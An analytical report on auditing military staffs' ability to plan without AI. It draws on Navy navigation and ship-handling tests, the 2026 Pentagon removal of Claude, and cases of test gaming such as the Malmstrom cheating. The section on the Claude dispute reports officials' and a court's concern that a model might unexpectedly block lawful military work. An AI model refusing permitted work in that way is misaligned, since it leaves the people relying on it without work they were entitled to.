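DOT&E's 2020 assessment found that commands that routinely trained under cyber-attack were better at sustaining their critical missions. This is some evidence that realistic practice is worthwhile, but commands that agree to be attacked may already be better run, so practice may not explain the whole difference. The evidence also concerns hacking rather than AI, and DOT&E, as a testing office, would be expected to favor more testing.

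### Making room for a test without AI

DOT&E's remedy is to give every major exercise a "fight-through objective". Working through a cyber-attack would then be part of the exercise's purpose, and a director who prevented it would fail to meet an objective. The same approach would work for AI. If an exercise's official aims included planning one operation without AI, switching the software back on during that planning would count as a failure.

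An army could also avoid most of the conflict by testing staffs without deploying battalions or aircraft. A planning audit needs only a staff, a written order, some maps and a few assessors. A brigade could run one at its home base in 24 hours, and a bad plan wouldn't waste other units' time.

The arrangement that Harrell describes also offers a way to test planning without AI inside a large exercise. The planners who work on the battle after next have about two days before anyone needs their plan. A director could take AI away from them for one cycle while a second group plans the same battle with AI. If the plan made by hand is poor, the division uses the other one, and its brigades lose no training. The auditors also get two plans for the same problem, made at the same time from the same data.

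This would take more people. A division's long-range planning cell has nine authorised posts and draws on experts from the rest of the headquarters, who would have to keep AI-made material away from the group that is planning by hand. But Harrell rejects a shortage of people as an excuse for undermanned planning cells, noting that some divisions are authorised more than 580 headquarters personnel. The test would still cover only part of the staff, so it could supplement a full audit but not replace it.

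### Proposals from military education

Most other proposals are about educating individual officers. *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education*, a 2026 article, proposes a training sequence for military academies. Cadets first learn navigation, concealment and reporting "unplugged", then add digital tools. Finally, instructors remove or corrupt those tools while the cadets are under stress. The academy grades cadets both on this last phase and on how they perform when all the tools work normally.

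The grading is probably the most important part, because students tend to work on whatever earns marks. Corrupting a tool also tests whether cadets notice when the AI is confidently wrong, whereas they know there is a problem if it disappears. The article recommends exercises of this kind, in which students must justify accepting or rejecting the AI's answer. It also proposes training for "dependency shocks", such as a software outage or a company restricting its satellite service.

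The sequence is meant for cadets and new platoon leaders, who command a few dozen soldiers, and the article reports no trial of it. The method should transfer fairly well to a new staff officer, who could plan two or three operations by hand before getting an account on the planning software. That would deal with officers never learning the skill, but it would not stop the skill from fading five years later.

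Major Amanda Collazzo, a US Air Force drone pilot, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that military schools should restrict AI so that future leaders can still solve problems when it is unavailable. The school experiment in Turkey gives her argument some support, although the AI tutor that gave students hints did no detectable harm. Schools may therefore be able to forbid AI that gives finished answers and still allow AI that teaches.

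Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want academies to require "narrative audits", which record commanders' reasoning so that others can hold them to it. They also propose exercises in challenging a commander's thinking, and command records with an analogue fallback. A written account of why a commander accepted the near-bank defence would be valuable if the defence later collapsed, but it would be poor evidence of the ability to plan without AI, because people can often give good reasons for a plan they could not have produced themselves.

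An army that wanted to certify whole staffs would have to repeat the test fairly often, because officers move on. If a third of a staff leaves each year, only about 44 per cent of the officers who passed will still be there after two years (⅔ × ⅔), so the certificate will no longer apply to most of the staff. Testing once a year, and again after a large turnover, would be more informative, but it would also give staffs more chances to learn what the test looks like.

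None of these exercises and proposals is a routine audit in which a staff plans without AI and outsiders score its options. Some armed force may already run one without saying so. The Pentagon classifies its report on each command's cyber assessment, and an enemy deciding whether to cut a headquarters off from its software would also want the scores from an AI-free audit.

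## Two US Navy precedents: celestial navigation and ship-handling checks

The US Navy has twice worried that its officers had lost a basic skill. In 2015 it resumed teaching them to navigate by the stars, in case GPS failed. In 2018, after two fatal collisions, it tested a random sample of junior officers on ship handling.

### Navigating by the stars

Celestial navigation finds a ship's position from the sun, moon, planets or stars. According to the handbook *Celestial Navigation*, a navigator needs a sextant, a clock and an almanac. The sextant measures how high a star is above the horizon. The almanac gives the point on the Earth's surface directly beneath the star at that moment. If the star were straight overhead, at 90°, the ship would be at that point, and every degree lower puts the ship 60 nautical miles further away. A star at 50° is 40° short of overhead, so the ship is somewhere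 on a circle 2,400 nautical miles from that point. A second star gives another circle. The two circles cross in two places, usually so far apart that the navigator knows which one is right, and a third star serves as a check.

Misreading the angle by a sixtieth of a degree moves the circle by a nautical mile, and a clock error of four seconds can do the same. In AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, who teaches navigation at the Academy, says a skilled navigator may get within 1.5 miles, whereas GPS is accurate to within feet. The arithmetic is also laborious. In the 1990s, students at the Academy sometimes entered 20 figures for each star. A Navy program called STELLA can now do this work. *Sight Reductions*, a chapter of a navigation manual, puts the program's accuracy at about 30 metres, far better than anyone can measure with a sextant.

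The Naval Academy taught celestial navigation for more than a century. In 1998 it dropped the required course, which a review had judged outdated, and added lessons on computer navigation. AP reports that the Navy ended all celestial training in the fleet in 2006, restored it for ships' navigators in 2011, and brought it back to the Academy in 2015. The Navy planned to start training enlisted sailors the following autumn. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, says the Academy removed the subject in 2006. Both dates may be right, because AP reports that some lessons continued for a few years after the full course ended.

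The main public reason for the return was the threat of cyber-attack. Rogers told AP that the Navy had moved to computers because they are "great", but that this left it with "no backup". Arneson adds that electrical faults, worn equipment and satellite malfunctions can also leave a ship without GPS, and that cyber-attacks are not the most likely cause. The Navy had some warning of the cyber threat a year before the Academy dropped its course. *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats* (Lin, 2015) recalls a 1997 military exercise that exposed serious weaknesses in the Pentagon's networks. A Navy captain who knew the results told Lin that the first job on returning to sea would be to drill the ship's crew without electronics.

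Star sights can also reveal that an electronic chart is wrong when it appears to be working. Some charts keep moving the ship's symbol at its last known course and speed after they lose GPS, according to a 2017 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association. A sight accurate to 1.5 miles would show that a ship in mid-ocean was twenty miles off course, but it would be useless in a harbour. A planning staff's unaided work might similarly be good enough to expose a badly wrong AI plan but too rough to settle whether a convoy will arrive at 14:00 or 14:30.

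### A course or a capacity?

The restored teaching at the Academy took up only three hours of a larger navigation course, with slides, homework and tests. AP notes that this would not make students skilled with a sextant, which the Academy had tested students on in the 1990s. Arneson reports that nearly 600 students a year also encounter celestial navigation on summer training cruises.

When the Navy resumed teaching celestial navigation, the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it, shared its materials. Retired Navy captain Terry Carraway had set up a volunteer foundation in the 1980s to preserve the skill. It would have been another source of teachers, but it disbanded in 2002 as its old navigators died. An army that stopped teaching officers to plan by hand might have no similar source of materials or teachers, because its allies are adopting the same software at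 the same time.

The current rules require much more than three hours of theory. Under the Navy's manual for ships' navigation departments, ships should be ready to operate when GPS and similar signals are degraded. In an article that the Libertarian Institute reposted, navigators write that since 2015 the manual has also required every ship to complete a set round of celestial sights and calculations every day. They say that any graduate of the Navy's courses for surface navigators or quartermasters (enlisted navigation specialists) can navigate by the stars with STELLA, paper charts and plotting sheets, but that many do not practise regularly at sea.

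The Coast Guard has had the same trouble, although its rules require its largest ships to maintain proficiency in celestial navigation. According to the Naval Institute article, most sextants get more attention during annual property inventories than from watch officers. This is one writer's impression, but it agrees with what the Navy's navigators describe. A ship can pass an inventory with a sextant that nobody on board can use, and a brigade could likewise own a full set of paper maps without being able to plan with them.

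The USS Essex carried out a much harder exercise, a trial voyage during which the crew could not use any electrical navigation equipment, according to an account quoted in The Daily Parker's *Navigating by the stars* (2025). The ban covered GPS, the ship's electronic charts and STELLA. Banning STELLA was sensible because a crew that has lost only GPS can still use software for the arithmetic.

The Navy does not appear to publish accuracy figures or pass rates for celestial navigation across the fleet. Civilian training programs are more open about their standards for competence. Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *All Deck Assessments*, for example, requires students to adjust a sextant until its index error, a fixed error in its readings, is below one minute of arc. The Navy could produce much better evidence with little extra work. If ships really take sights every day, a navigator could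 write down the position calculated from the stars before looking at the GPS position, then record the distance between the two. A year of these entries would show which ships can navigate by the stars and how accurately.

Without those figures, it is unclear how many ships could find their position today with the electronics off. The Navy has clearly rebuilt a course, and it probably now has a group of navigators who learned the method once and could recover it with practice.

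### The 2018 ship-handling checks

In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald hit a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. Two months later the USS John S. McCain collided with a merchant ship near Singapore, killing ten. The Navy's reviews found that poor training and inexperience in ship-handling had contributed to the collisions.

The Navy could not easily tell how far skills had fallen because it had once cut this training without measuring the effect. *Navy Readiness* (2019), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes how in 2003 the Navy replaced a six-month course for new officers with software to study aboard their first ship, saving about $50 million a year. In 2010, GAO found that the Navy had no measure of how the change had affected officers' performance. The Navy agreed that it should develop one but did not, though it brought back classroom and simulator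 training late that year.

From January to March 2018, the Navy's school for surface warfare officers tested 164 officers of the deck, who run the bridge during a watch on the captain's behalf. All were on their first tour at sea, and their captains had already certified them for the job. The school chose them at random from 61 ships. In a Naval Postgraduate School study, *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency*, Cunha and Dearth (2019) report that participation was mandatory and everyone chosen took part. This matters because volunteers would probably have been more confident than average.

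The officers signed an agreement not to reveal the questions and filled in a survey about their experience. They then took written exams on seamanship and on the "rules of the road", the international rules for avoiding collisions. After a briefing like the one before a real watch, each took over the bridge of a simulated ship. School staff played the rest of the bridge team and wore civilian clothes so that their higher rank would not intimidate the officers being tested. An officer who had commanded a ship played the captain and followed a script of hazards and expected decisions.

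The senior assessor scored each decision, then gave an overall grade. GAO notes that the inspectors were independent of the tested officers' chain of command. The Navy did not intend to punish anyone for a bad result, according to U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Surface Warfare* (2018). The table's last column gives the range in which the result would probably have fallen if the Navy had tested every first-tour officer of the deck.

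| Overall grade | Officers | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concerns | 27 | 16% | 12–23% |
| Some concerns | 108 | 66% | 58–73% |
| Significant concerns | 29 | 18% | 13–24% |

The true ranges are probably a little wider, because officers from the same ship share a captain and a sailing schedule, so their scores are not fully independent. Even so, the sample was large enough to show that fewer than a quarter of these officers could do the job without raising concerns.

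Navy Times reports that many officers struggled with radar in the checks, and that those who got into imminent danger of collision often could not act quickly enough to escape it. The Navy said in an internal message that the officers knew the rules of the road but had trouble applying them, especially in poor visibility. This resembles the finding that airline pilots keep their hand skills better than their judgement. But Cunha and Dearth report low pass rates on both written exams, so the officers may also have known the rules less well than the Navy said. In response, the Navy increased radar teaching in its basic course from two hours to eleven and created simulator drills for escaping a collision.

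### The argument over the results

Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who led the Navy's surface force in the Pacific, called the results "sobering" in the internal message but told The Washington Times (2018) that he was "very pleased". He said the Navy had deliberately tested its most junior qualified officers and had refused when ships tried to send their "most seasoned" people.

Brown's point limits what the results show. Officers on later tours have more experience, so the finding that five out of six raised concerns may not hold for all the Navy's bridge officers. But all the officers tested were qualified to run a bridge, and some had done so for a whole deployment. Officials at the school told GAO that the 29 with significant problems probably should not have been qualified, partly because they had broken fundamental rules.

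Brown also told Defense News, in an interview that Navy Times carried, that the scores formed a bell curve, with a few strong officers, a few weak ones and many in the middle. Almost any group would show that pattern, and it only shows how officers compare with one another, so even those in the middle could be unsafe.

The labels made the argument harder to settle. Cunha and Dearth point out that "some concerns" could mean either a pass or a failure. The pass rate is 82 per cent if that grade counts as a pass and 16 per cent if it doesn't. An auditor of planning staffs should decide before the test which grades mean that a staff can do its job.

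The study found other weaknesses in the scoring. One assessor graded everyone in Norfolk, Jacksonville and Everett, while three others each covered one of the remaining areas. If officers in San Diego scored badly, the analysts could not tell whether the officers were weak or the assessor was strict. Officers with the same total for individual skills also sometimes got different overall grades, apparently because the assessors had no common method for converting totals into grades. Assigning assessors to officers at random would have dealt with the first problem, and having two assessors grade each officer separately would have shown how inconsistent the overall grades were.

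Cunha and Dearth found that officers with more than 60 days on watch as officer of the deck were 15 percentage points more likely to pass than those with fewer. The type of ship made no clear difference. Officers who reported more experience in dense traffic did worse, perhaps because those from quiet ports call traffic "dense" when those from busy ports would not. Many of the models left about 80 per cent of the variation in scores unexplained. Of the 20 ships that had an officer whose performance raised significant concerns, eight also had one whose performance raised none, so a ship's training programme cannot fully explain its officers' results.

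A second study with the same main title, Cunha and Salazar's *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (2020), analysed a random sample of 66 officers tested in 2019 and, unlike the first, found no correlation between experience and proficiency. The sample may have been too small to detect one. An army should be cautious about assuming that a fixed number of days spent planning by hand will make an officer competent.

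### What happened to the test

By July 2019 the Navy had given the test to 38 more officers, and GAO reports that they did no better than those tested in 2018. The Navy replied that all 38 had taken their basic course in 2017, before the training changed. The result is therefore almost no evidence about the new courses. At most it suggests that two years of attention to safety had not on its own improved skills, which GAO found concerning.

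With only 38 officers, the test could also have missed a real improvement. If the share with no concerns had risen from 16 to 28 per cent, chance could still easily have explained the difference. The larger 2019 sample, which probably includes these 38, is somewhat more informative. Cunha and Salazar describe its distribution of scores as almost identical to 2018's.

However, the two groups were at different stages. The 2018 officers were still serving on their first ships, and many had qualified recently. The 2019 officers had reached the end of their first tour, and most had not stood a watch in the previous 90 days. The 2019 group's extra experience may have helped them, and their lack of recent practice may have hurt them. An army would face the same problem if it tested staffs in the middle of an exercise season one year and after the summer holidays the next.

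Some early evidence suggested that the new training worked. In 2018 the school tested 18 people who had taken a trial version of a new four-week course and had never served at sea. GAO reports that in some cases they outperformed qualified officers with more than a year at sea. *Navy Not Doing Enough to Evaluate Training Changes After Deadly Collisions* (2019) quotes the Navy's view that later graduates "reflect vast improvements". But these students took the test soon after weeks of simulator training, and the school was grading its own course. Testing them again after a year or two on a ship would have given stronger evidence.

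In 2019 the Navy planned to stop using the test after 2021 and rely on a new check at the end of a later course. GAO calculated that graduates of the full new training would not finish their first tour until about spring 2024. The test would therefore end a little over two years before the Navy could use it to judge the full training, on which it planned to spend more than $467 million. GAO also warned that scores on a different test could not be compared with the 2018 baseline. The new check might be easier or harder, officers might get extra instruction before retaking it, and a failure could affect their careers.

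The Navy answered that it would test officers throughout their careers and that the real goal was to produce better captains, which takes about 16 years. GAO replied that most officers leave before then and that junior officers do most of the ship-driving.

The Navy did make some of its tests stricter. Officers seeking command could previously retake a ship-handling test until they passed, but in 2018 the school limited them to three attempts. Five of the 256 officers it assessed that year lost the chance to advance. If staffs could retake a planning test indefinitely, it would likewise identify only those that had not passed yet.

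GAO's online page for *Navy Readiness*, which tracks its recommendations, shows that the Navy completed a second fleet-wide round of the original test in April 2020. The Navy then moved to ten assessments spread over an officer's career, and reported in March 2022 that all ten were in place. By February 2024 it had compared the logbooks of more than 1,400 officers with their scores on the new assessments. It now has far more data than in 2018, but the new scores are on a different scale.

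Some of the analysis has been slow. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021), a later study of officers' careers, recommended that the Navy evaluate whether it was assigning so many new officers to each ship that they had to compete for practice. The Navy had gathered more than 3,200 sets of data on this by October 2024, but GAO had received no evaluation by December.

The most recent account, a Navy article titled *A new era of maritime excellence* (Goulette, 2026), is favourable but gives no scores. It reports that officers can now expect more than 800 hours in simulators, up from about 300, and must pass ship-handling assessments at several points in their careers. Officers who get this much extra practice are quite likely better at driving ships, but the Navy does not appear to have published a result comparable to the 27 out of 164.

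### Applying the precedents to planning staffs

The Navy restored celestial navigation but published no measure of that skill. It did score ship-handling, but the officers in the simulator had radar and an electronic chart system, so their scores do not measure unaided capacity. Using the radar was one of the things they did badly. The scores also do not show whether electronic navigation or the Navy's 2003 course cut changed officers' skill, because there were no comparable scores from before either change. A planning audit would need to combine the random selection and outside assessors of the 2018 checks with a tool ban like the one aboard the Essex.

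Celestial navigation is much easier to test than planning because a ship has only one correct position. A navigator can compare a star sight with GPS and know within minutes that it was four miles off. A staff that compares its own plan for holding a bridge with an AI's plan can see that the two differ but not which is better, so a planning audit needs experienced judges.

One person can fix a ship's position, so the Navy could reasonably give most officers three hours of theory and concentrate practice on navigators and quartermasters. An army that copied this policy might train two officers per brigade to plan by hand and consider itself safe. Those two might design a sound defence at the bridge, but nobody could calculate by hand how much ammunition the guns need or when the enemy could arrive. Every staff section needs someone who can do its part of the planning by hand.

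Ship-handling is closer to staff work, since the officer of the deck has to judge an uncertain situation, use other people's information and decide in time. It still has clearer rules than planning, and mistakes show up sooner. A ship that turns the wrong way may hit something within minutes, whereas a brigade might not find out for two days that its reserve is too small, or might never find out if the enemy attacks elsewhere.

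The Navy was also able to test officers one at a time, and it tested 164 in three months. Few armies could spare that many brigade staffs, but the Navy's use of actors suggests how they could get larger samples. An auditor could choose 164 majors at random and give each a correct mission analysis, paper maps and eight hours to develop a course of action. Assessors would play the intelligence and supply officers and answer questions from a script. The margin of error would be about six percentage points for a share like the Navy's 16 per cent, and at most about eight for any other share.

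Such a test would show fairly cheaply how many planners can build a sound plan without AI. It could also compare officers who learned to plan before AI arrived with those who have always had it, though the older officers would have the advantage of more experience. It would not show whether the real intelligence officer knows the answers or whether the sections talk to each other, so the army would still have to test some whole staffs.

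An army that started such a test would eventually want to change it, as the Navy did with its own. The scenario might have leaked, or planning methods might have changed. To keep scores comparable over time, the army could give both the old and new tests to the same officers for a year, with half taking the old test first. If officers who scored 60 on the old test typically scored 70 on the new one, analysts could adjust for the difference in later years.

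## An unplanned test: the order to remove Claude from Pentagon systems

In March 2026, a week into a war with Iran, the Pentagon ordered its commanders to remove Anthropic's Claude from their systems. The order took the tool away from people who used it for real work and did not know whether they would get it back, though nobody intended this as a test of unaided planning.

### The dispute and the order

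Anthropic was the first AI company approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. In February 2026 Claude was still the only model on them, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), although three rivals were available on unclassified systems.

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". It said a vendor should not restrict the lawful use of a critical tool, and that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited. An official told Axios that the military could not negotiate individual cases or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking something.

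After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in letters dated 3 March. The government had reportedly never applied that label to an American company. Three days later Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Claude on defence work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for a mission-critical activity with "no viable alternative".

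On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies to put their AI on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The 180 days ran out on 2 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, said that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September.

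Hegseth made the designation under two different laws, and the courts have disagreed about it. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version as unlawful retaliation, but the ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) gives both sides' reasons. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree.

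The appeals court's majority took seriously the danger that an over-restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. A cut cable could also make an operation fail by cutting off access to the model. If an operation would fail because its AI stopped for any reason, the staff has too little capacity to work without it.

### What users did

Most of the public evidence about users comes from a Reuters article that Air Force Times carried early in the phase-out. Many of the people it quotes are anonymous, and nearly all of them had a stake in the outcome.

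| What happened, or might happen | Who said so | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| Some data queries went back to manual work in Excel | A Pentagon official | Considered the order wasteful |
| Some staff delayed because they were still building automated workflows with Claude | A Pentagon technologist | Worked among people who would lose those workflows |
| One agency would delay, expecting a deal before the deadline | The chief information officer of an unnamed federal agency, perhaps outside the Pentagon | Wanted to avoid an unnecessary migration |
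| Career IT staff hated the order, and Claude was "the best" model | An IT contractor | Had seen operators finally become comfortable with AI |
| Certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security | Had helped the military adopt chatbots |
| Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" | Michael, quoted by Vincent | Needed the switch to look successful |

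The return to Excel is the closest any of these accounts comes to describing unaided work. It suggests that some staff could still search a large dataset by hand, but the official did not say how long it took or how many mistakes they made. People may also have stopped running some queries because each one now took an afternoon. That would be a bigger loss than the move to Excel and much harder for a reporter to discover.

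Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months is for certifying a replacement system, not for people relearning their jobs. It was too long for Maven, if Michael is right that Maven switched in less than six months. One possible reason is that, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon had given a board the power to waive testing requirements not set by law.

Staff who expected Claude to return had little reason to relearn older methods, and the court rulings gave them some grounds for hope, so they could reasonably have decided to wait. A judge sided with Anthropic on 26 March, but an appeals court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026).

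Generals and combatant commanders were soon calling small defence AI companies to find a replacement, according to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026). Their staffs may still have been able to work by hand, since buying a replacement would be sensible either way. By September one official had told Vincent of an "edict" to the official's own team that nobody could bring in a product without running it through AI at least once. The official wanted to force people to learn the new skill. A planning staff under that rule would never produce a human-only option set.

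### How good the evidence is

As a test, the withdrawal had two advantages over an exercise. The Missouri air crews knew their internet would return after four days, whereas Claude's users did not know whether they had lost it for a month or for good. They also could not rehearse, although press reports of the Pentagon's threats gave them a couple of weeks' warning.

But the removal was slow and probably did not affect the people who were fighting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The campaign began at the end of February and lasted 38 days. If Stanley's estimate was right, the staffs running it had Claude throughout, so the removal never forced them to finish a plan by hand.

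Claude was also used less for planning than for sifting and summarising intelligence reports, which a source familiar with its military uses described to CBS News as its main task. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, describes it as a chatbot that sat on top of existing software. A staff that lost Claude would still have had that software, with its maps and data. For the brigade at the bridge, this would be like losing the assistant that summarises the division's order while officers continued to design the defence themselves.

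No public account says how long it took to make a plan between Claude's removal and the arrival of a replacement, or how good the plan was. The only comparison of working times comes from an official who told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude account at home was worth four hours on government systems. That is one person's impression, and the official blamed missing features, such as AI agents and access to email, rather than the loss of Claude.

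The Pentagon did collect better data on a different question, namely which models supported operations best. From early March, 25 "power users" in five regional commands compared models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. A senior official described the trial to Bloomberg but withheld the results (*Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*, The Star, 2026). The article mentions no round without AI, though adding one would have taken little extra work. Power users don't represent the whole force, but they would probably miss AI most, so their scores without it would have been especially interesting.

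### A second AI as the backup

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute. That supports a simple alternative to testing whether people can plan without AI, which is to use a second AI planner as the backup.

A second model is a good answer to the loss of a single supplier. Lockheed Martin, a large arms manufacturer, said it expected "minimal impacts" from losing Claude because it did not depend on any one supplier of language models. The claim is plausible, though Lockheed had customers to reassure. A second model would continue to handle hundreds of small jobs, such as summarising reports, which officers could do by hand only by neglecting other work. Maintaining one would also take less of their time than regular practice without AI.

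But the second model has to be ready in advance. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models is simple, and the magazine reports that the swap itself takes minutes. Adapting the prompts and software to the new model takes longer. Maven used prompts and workflows that people had built with Anthropic's coding tool, and one of Reuters' sources said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. The power users also found that different models needed different prompts. A brigade that first opened its backup at hour 16 of 24 would have to learn to use it while the enemy approached.

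Suppliers are also not entirely independent of one another. OpenAI, which signed a deal to replace Anthropic on classified networks, said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it later amended its agreement (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Two companies with similar limits could both clash with the same customer over the same operation.

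When the network fails, a second model in the same cloud becomes unavailable along with the first. Suppose each model is out of action 1 per cent of the time for reasons that affect only that model, and the network is down for another 1 per cent. A staff with one model then has no AI about 2 per cent of the time. A second model reduces this to about 1.01 per cent, but six more would only bring it down to 1 per cent. Only a model on the headquarters' own computers would help with the remaining network failures.

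Suppose two models each overlook the enemy's boats in 20 per cent of their plans for the bridge. If their errors are independent, both overlook the boats in 4 per cent of cases. If they tend to share errors, and the second overlooks the boats in 60 per cent of the cases where the first does, both overlook them in 12 per cent, and the staff may feel reassured because the models agree.

No account of the withdrawal measures how often the models made the same mistakes. The official who described the power-user trial said that models responded differently to the same prompts, which is mildly encouraging, but two differently worded plans can both omit the boats. The Pentagon could measure this by giving several models the same problems, each with known traps, and counting how often the models fall into the same traps.

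A commander who catches one AI model inventing a river crossing may be happy to try another. If two models fail in one week, the commander is likely to distrust AI in general, including a third model.

Kahn worries that users will keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement makes new ones. The staff would then be worst at catching errors just after the switch, when it most needs to. If the two models recommend different defences, somebody also has to choose between them, which takes much of the same judgement as planning by hand.

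An army should therefore buy the second model and test how quickly a staff can switch to it. It should separately test how well the staff plans with no AI, because a good score on the first test is no evidence of how the staff would do on the second.

### Recording the next withdrawal

The Pentagon could have turned the removal of Claude into an audit without delaying it. For each staff, someone would have needed to record:

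- when the staff lost Claude, when a replacement arrived, and what other tools it had in between;
- the planning times for several plans before the loss and several after;
- copies of those plans, with the dates removed for blind scoring;
- the tasks that people moved to Excel, gave to another model or dropped;
- the errors that reviewers caught, and whether a person or a model had made them;
- any use of personal AI accounts;
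- what superiors had told the staff about when the tool would return.

Much of this could come from software logs and saved files. The times would need the most care, because a staff does not get the same mission twice. Comparing staffs that lost the tool in different months would help. Suppose staffs that lose it in May go from needing ten hours to produce a first usable option to needing fifteen, while staffs that still have it go from ten to eleven because missions have become harder. Losing the tool then accounts for about four of the five extra hours.

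Because the removal was going to be gradual, the Pentagon could have chosen by lot which headquarters lost Claude first. At headquarters that were not supporting the war, it could also have left two weeks between removing Claude and introducing its replacement, so that the comparison would not mostly measure the switch from one AI to another. The comparison would then show how much performance dropped when staffs lost AI, but it would not measure the skilling effect.

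Some staffs may never have used such a tool. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said the service would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Marine staffs that had no other language model at the time could have provided a rough baseline, although they differ from Army staffs in many other ways.

Davies's office may also hold the applications for exemptions. Applicants had to argue that a mission-critical activity had no viable alternative to Claude. Together, the applications would list the work that commands believed they could not do without it. Some applicants surely exaggerated to keep the tool, so an auditor should treat the list as tasks to test first.

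Ordinary outages are much more common than government bans, and they come without notice. A tool that is down 1 per cent of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. A headquarters could require its staff to save their drafts and note the time whenever the AI fails, and again when it returns. Many outages would be too short to be useful, because a staff that expects its software back in twenty minutes will probably just wait. An auditor might count only outages longer than three hours and compare them with equally busy normal periods, since software may fail more often when everyone is using it.

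## When tests become rehearsed performances

A staff that knows the date of an audit has time to prepare for it, which it would not have before a software outage. Missile crews and company commanders have at times prepared for inspections instead of for their jobs, and the records of those cases help show how a test of planning without AI could go wrong.

### How a measure loses its meaning

The accounting scholar Michael Power, in *The Audit Society* (1997), describes how auditing spread rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, moving beyond company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power traces this growth to political demands for accountability and control, and calls audits "rituals of verification". Auditors can seldom watch the work, so they check the organisation's records of it. The organisation learns to keep records that are easy to check, and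 the audit reassures everyone without establishing whether the work is any good. If a brigade had to plan one operation a month without AI, an auditor of this kind would accept a signed form as evidence, even if the staff had done no planning.

Critics asked what mechanism makes such effects persist. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers with a model in which leaving an audit trail shapes the organisation itself.

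The problem gets worse when commanders' careers depend on the score. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Suppose a staff's score is its unaided capacity plus what it gains by preparing for the test. One staff has a capacity of 70 and gains 5 points, for a score of 75. Another has a capacity of 55 but drills for a month and gains 25, for a score of 80. An army that promotes commanders on this score will promote the second commander, whose staff has less unaided capacity, and the first will have a reason to drill for a month the next year.

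Once every staff gains 25 points this way, the ranking is right again, but the army overestimates all its staffs by 25 points. A test can therefore mislead the army about which staff is best, how good the staffs are, or both.

### Cheating on a nuclear missile exam

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana is responsible for 150 nuclear missiles. In 2013 its missile officers took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90 per cent. Investigators looking into drug use then found test answers on officers' phones. The test that started the scandal covered officers' ability to carry out the nuclear mission, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room* (2014).

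At a base with roughly 200 missile officers, the number implicated rose from 34 to 92 within weeks and reached 100 by late March 2014. In the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson said investigators had reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79. Four officers were at the centre of the answer-sharing, which went back as far as November 2011. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks down the 79: 71 had sent or received answers, three had asked for answers without getting them, and five had known and kept quiet.

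The investigators mainly blamed the drive for perfect scores. Commanders used the results as their main, and sometimes only, basis for promotions, so officers treated 95 per cent as a failure. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James called it a "terrible irony" that they had cheated to get 100 per cent, not to pass.

Commanders may also have known more than they admitted. The investigation found no evidence that they knew of the specific cheating, but nine lost their posts for poor oversight, and the head of the wing resigned. The Associated Press's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reports that 60.2 per cent of the missile officers who answered a survey agreed to some extent that squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour, and 10.4 per cent declined to answer the question.

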